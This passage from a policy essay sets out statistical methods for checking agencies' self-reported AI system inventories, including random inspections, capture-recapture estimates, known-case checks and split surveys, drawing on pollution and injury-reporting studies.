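Thirty inspections that find no violations therefore don't establish that everyone complies. In a small group, the upper limit on undetected violations is somewhat lower because each inspection covers a larger share of the group. If California had inspected 30 of the 165 agencies that declared nothing at any stage of the second survey and found no undeclared systems, up to 14 of the 165 could still plausibly have had one.

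The bound also assumes that inspectors miss nothing. If they find only a share s of violations, the bound rises to about 3/(ms), so inspectors who miss half of them would need 60 clean checks to reach 10%. At the 6% detection rate that the two reviews of hiring audits in New York City suggested, 30 clean checks would not rule out any violation rate, because even if all 30 employers were in violation, every check would come back clean about 16% of the time.

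An overseer who inspects only suspicious cases will probably find more violations, but can't tell from those cases how common violations are overall. The EPA also audits some plants at random.

Surprise visits help, but Schakenbach and colleagues warn that a plant may be shut down when the auditors arrive. Similarly, an agency may use a fraud model only at certain times of year, so inspectors should ask for past records as well as a demonstration.

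### Compare the official list with an independent one

Suppose an official inventory lists 40 AI systems. A researcher who has not seen it compiles another list from contracts and finds 30 systems that the rule covers. Twelve of them also appear in the inventory. The inventory therefore caught 12 of the researcher's 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all systems, its 40 entries are 40% of the total, which must be about 100:

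40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different systems, which leaves about 42 on neither list. Because only 12 systems appear on both, the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130 from sampling error alone.

Biologists use this method to count animals, and health researchers use it to count unreported cases. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more or less likely to be on the other. Large, well-known systems often break this assumption because they are easy for everyone to find. The lists then share too many entries, so the estimated total is too low and the inventory looks more complete than it is. If the lists in the example had shared 20 systems, the estimate would have been 60, and the inventory would have looked 67% complete.

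*Legionnaires' disease*, a study of how many cases doctors in Belgium's Wallonia region had reported in 2012, had this problem. Its second list came from microbiologists who were themselves obliged to report cases, so anyone on their list was more likely to be on the official one. A third list could have helped check this, but the other laboratories weren't independent either, and hospital records used a different definition of the disease.

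The estimated total can also be far too high. This happens when a journalist looks specifically for systems that an inventory has left out, because the resulting list will have few matches with the inventory. Critics' lists of omissions can show that an inventory is incomplete, but not by how much.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers of injuries at work. One listed 70,063 injuries, the other listed 44,075, and 31,189 were in both. The simple formula gives about 16,000 injuries in neither. After adjusting for workers' sex, age and country of birth, which can affect the chance of appearing in both registers, the researchers estimated 13,522. They also found that under-reporting was about 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs. A single completeness figure for an AI inventory could hide similar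 differences, such as between office assistants and police tools.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of work deaths in Norway, calls the method useful for estimating how many cases are missing from every register, but cautions that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. Before calculating, the overseer has to remove entries the rule doesn't cover and match systems that appear under different names on different lists. The formula doesn't work for a nil return, because an empty inventory shares no entries with any other list.

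### See whether known cases appear

An overseer can test a nil return against cases it already knows about. Before sending out a survey, it lists systems that the rule clearly covers and that other records show are in use, then checks whether the answers include them. California could have done this in 2024 with COMPAS, which the state's own regulations require the prison system to use.

The result also helps to estimate the candour rate. If agencies decide on each covered system separately and declare it with probability d, they omit all of k known systems with probability (1 − d)^k. For five systems, this probability is below 5% for any d above about 45%. If all five were missing, the overseer would therefore have good reason to think that agencies declare fewer than half of their systems.

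The systems an overseer already knows about tend to be the prominent ones. An agency that expects questions about a famous tool may declare it and omit an obscure one, so a good result on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one. The overseer should also keep its list private until the answers arrive, or agencies can declare only the systems on it.

### Ask more strictly and see whether the count changes

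California's count went from zero to eight between its first and second surveys, but several things changed at once. An overseer can learn more by using two forms in the same year. Half of the agencies, chosen at random, get the usual question, such as whether they use any high-risk system. The other half get concrete questions that need no legal judgement, such as whether any software gives staff a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and who sees it.

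Suppose 180 agencies take part and five declare a system, all in the half that received the detailed form. If the form made no difference, the chance that all five would be in that half is only about 3%. The overseer could then send the detailed form to everyone.

Detailed questions can also lead to wrong declarations, as happened in California, so the overseer has to check declarations before counting them. If both halves declare nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because even a clear question won't reveal a system that the respondent doesn't know about or is hiding.

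### Compare reports with outcomes

If reports of compliance are true, some outcome measured outside the reports should usually change. To test the reports, the overseer chooses one such outcome, writes down in advance how much it should change, and gets the data from someone other than the organisations that reported. For example, if every benefits agency says it has tested its software and corrected the errors, appeal tribunals should overturn fewer of the decisions that relied on the software.

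Appeals could also fall because people no longer know they can appeal, or because the agency made the form longer. When an outcome doesn't improve, as in the Ontario surgery study, it may be that nobody followed the procedure or that the procedure doesn't work. The overseer therefore also needs some direct observation.

An AI overseer also needs to know how closely reports normally match outcomes. Karplus and colleagues could better judge the areas of China with strict limits because they could compare them with plants under milder limits. An overseer could compare agencies that have little to gain from a false report with agencies that would have to withdraw an important system if they told the truth.

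### Cost, confidentiality and candour

Inspections take the most work. If each takes three staff days, 30 inspections take one person about four months, and halving the bound doubles the work. Self-reports can reduce this work when an overseer combines them with inspections. Stranlund and Chavez's *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement* shows this in a model of pollution permits. It also finds that in a competitive permit market the regulator doesn't need to watch some firms more closely than others, partly because every firm gains the same amount, the price of a permit, by hiding a ton of emissions. Agencies gain different amounts by hiding an AI system, so their overseer probably needs some targeted inspections as well as random ones.

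The other tests can take less work. Running two versions of a survey takes little more work than running one, and an overseer can look for known cases in an afternoon if someone has kept a list of them.

EPA publishes its emissions data, which lets traders and academics look for errors. AI overseers often can't do the same, because describing a fraud-detection model may help fraudsters and vendors may claim that their software is a trade secret. But overseers could still publish the results of these tests, which are mostly counts. An inspector with access to confidential entries could report checking 30 agencies and finding undeclared systems at two of them, without naming the systems. Outsiders would have to trust the inspector, which is easier if the inspector doesn't work for the body that compiled the inventory.

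Harsher checking could also make people less willing to admit problems. Schakenbach and colleagues believe that most violations in EPA's programme came from misunderstood rules, and that staff who answered plants' questions heard about problems that would otherwise have gone unreported. They helped run the programme and had no comparison group, so their view rests more on experience than on proof. Still, EPA combined that help with audits and automatic penalties, and the two don't seem to have conflicted.

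Kaplow and Shavell's incentive model supports the same conclusion, since violators come forward when they would lose less by admitting a violation than by risking discovery. An overseer could announce that agencies may add missing systems without criticism until a certain date, and that random inspections will begin the day after. This would work only once or twice, because agencies that expect another amnesty can wait for it. If inspections are meant only to estimate the violation rate, the overseer could promise to let agencies correct honest mistakes without a penalty and penalize only deliberate concealment.

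### What AI overseers could do now

Most of these tests need no new law. The table lists some that existing bodies could run with powers or access they already have.

| Overseer | Test it could run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Technology | Interview a random sample of the agencies that declared nothing, and send two versions of the survey | It would still depend largely on what agencies tell it |
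| New York State's technology office | Compare the inventory, including withheld entries, with state contracts | A contract doesn't show how an agency uses a product |
| OMB | Request the written explanations for a random sample of the 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then relabelled | The agencies wrote the explanations |
| GAO and New York's state comptroller | Inspect a random sample of agencies and look for known systems | Each audit covers only some agencies |
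| New York City's DCWP | Ask randomly chosen employers to demonstrate their hiring tools | It has declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints |
| The EU's AI Office | Compare companies' safety reports with incidents and its own evidence | Much of the evidence is confidential |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Draw random records of how models behaved and compare them with the company's account | The company decides how much access they get |

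OMB's test may be the easiest to start. Its memorandum already entitles it to see the explanations, so it would need to send about 30 requests and find someone competent to read the replies. If all 30 relabelling decisions were sound, probably no more than about eight of the 110 would be wrong. Someone who reads only the agency's explanation might miss a mistake, so OMB would also need to ask some of the staff who use the software what they do with its output.
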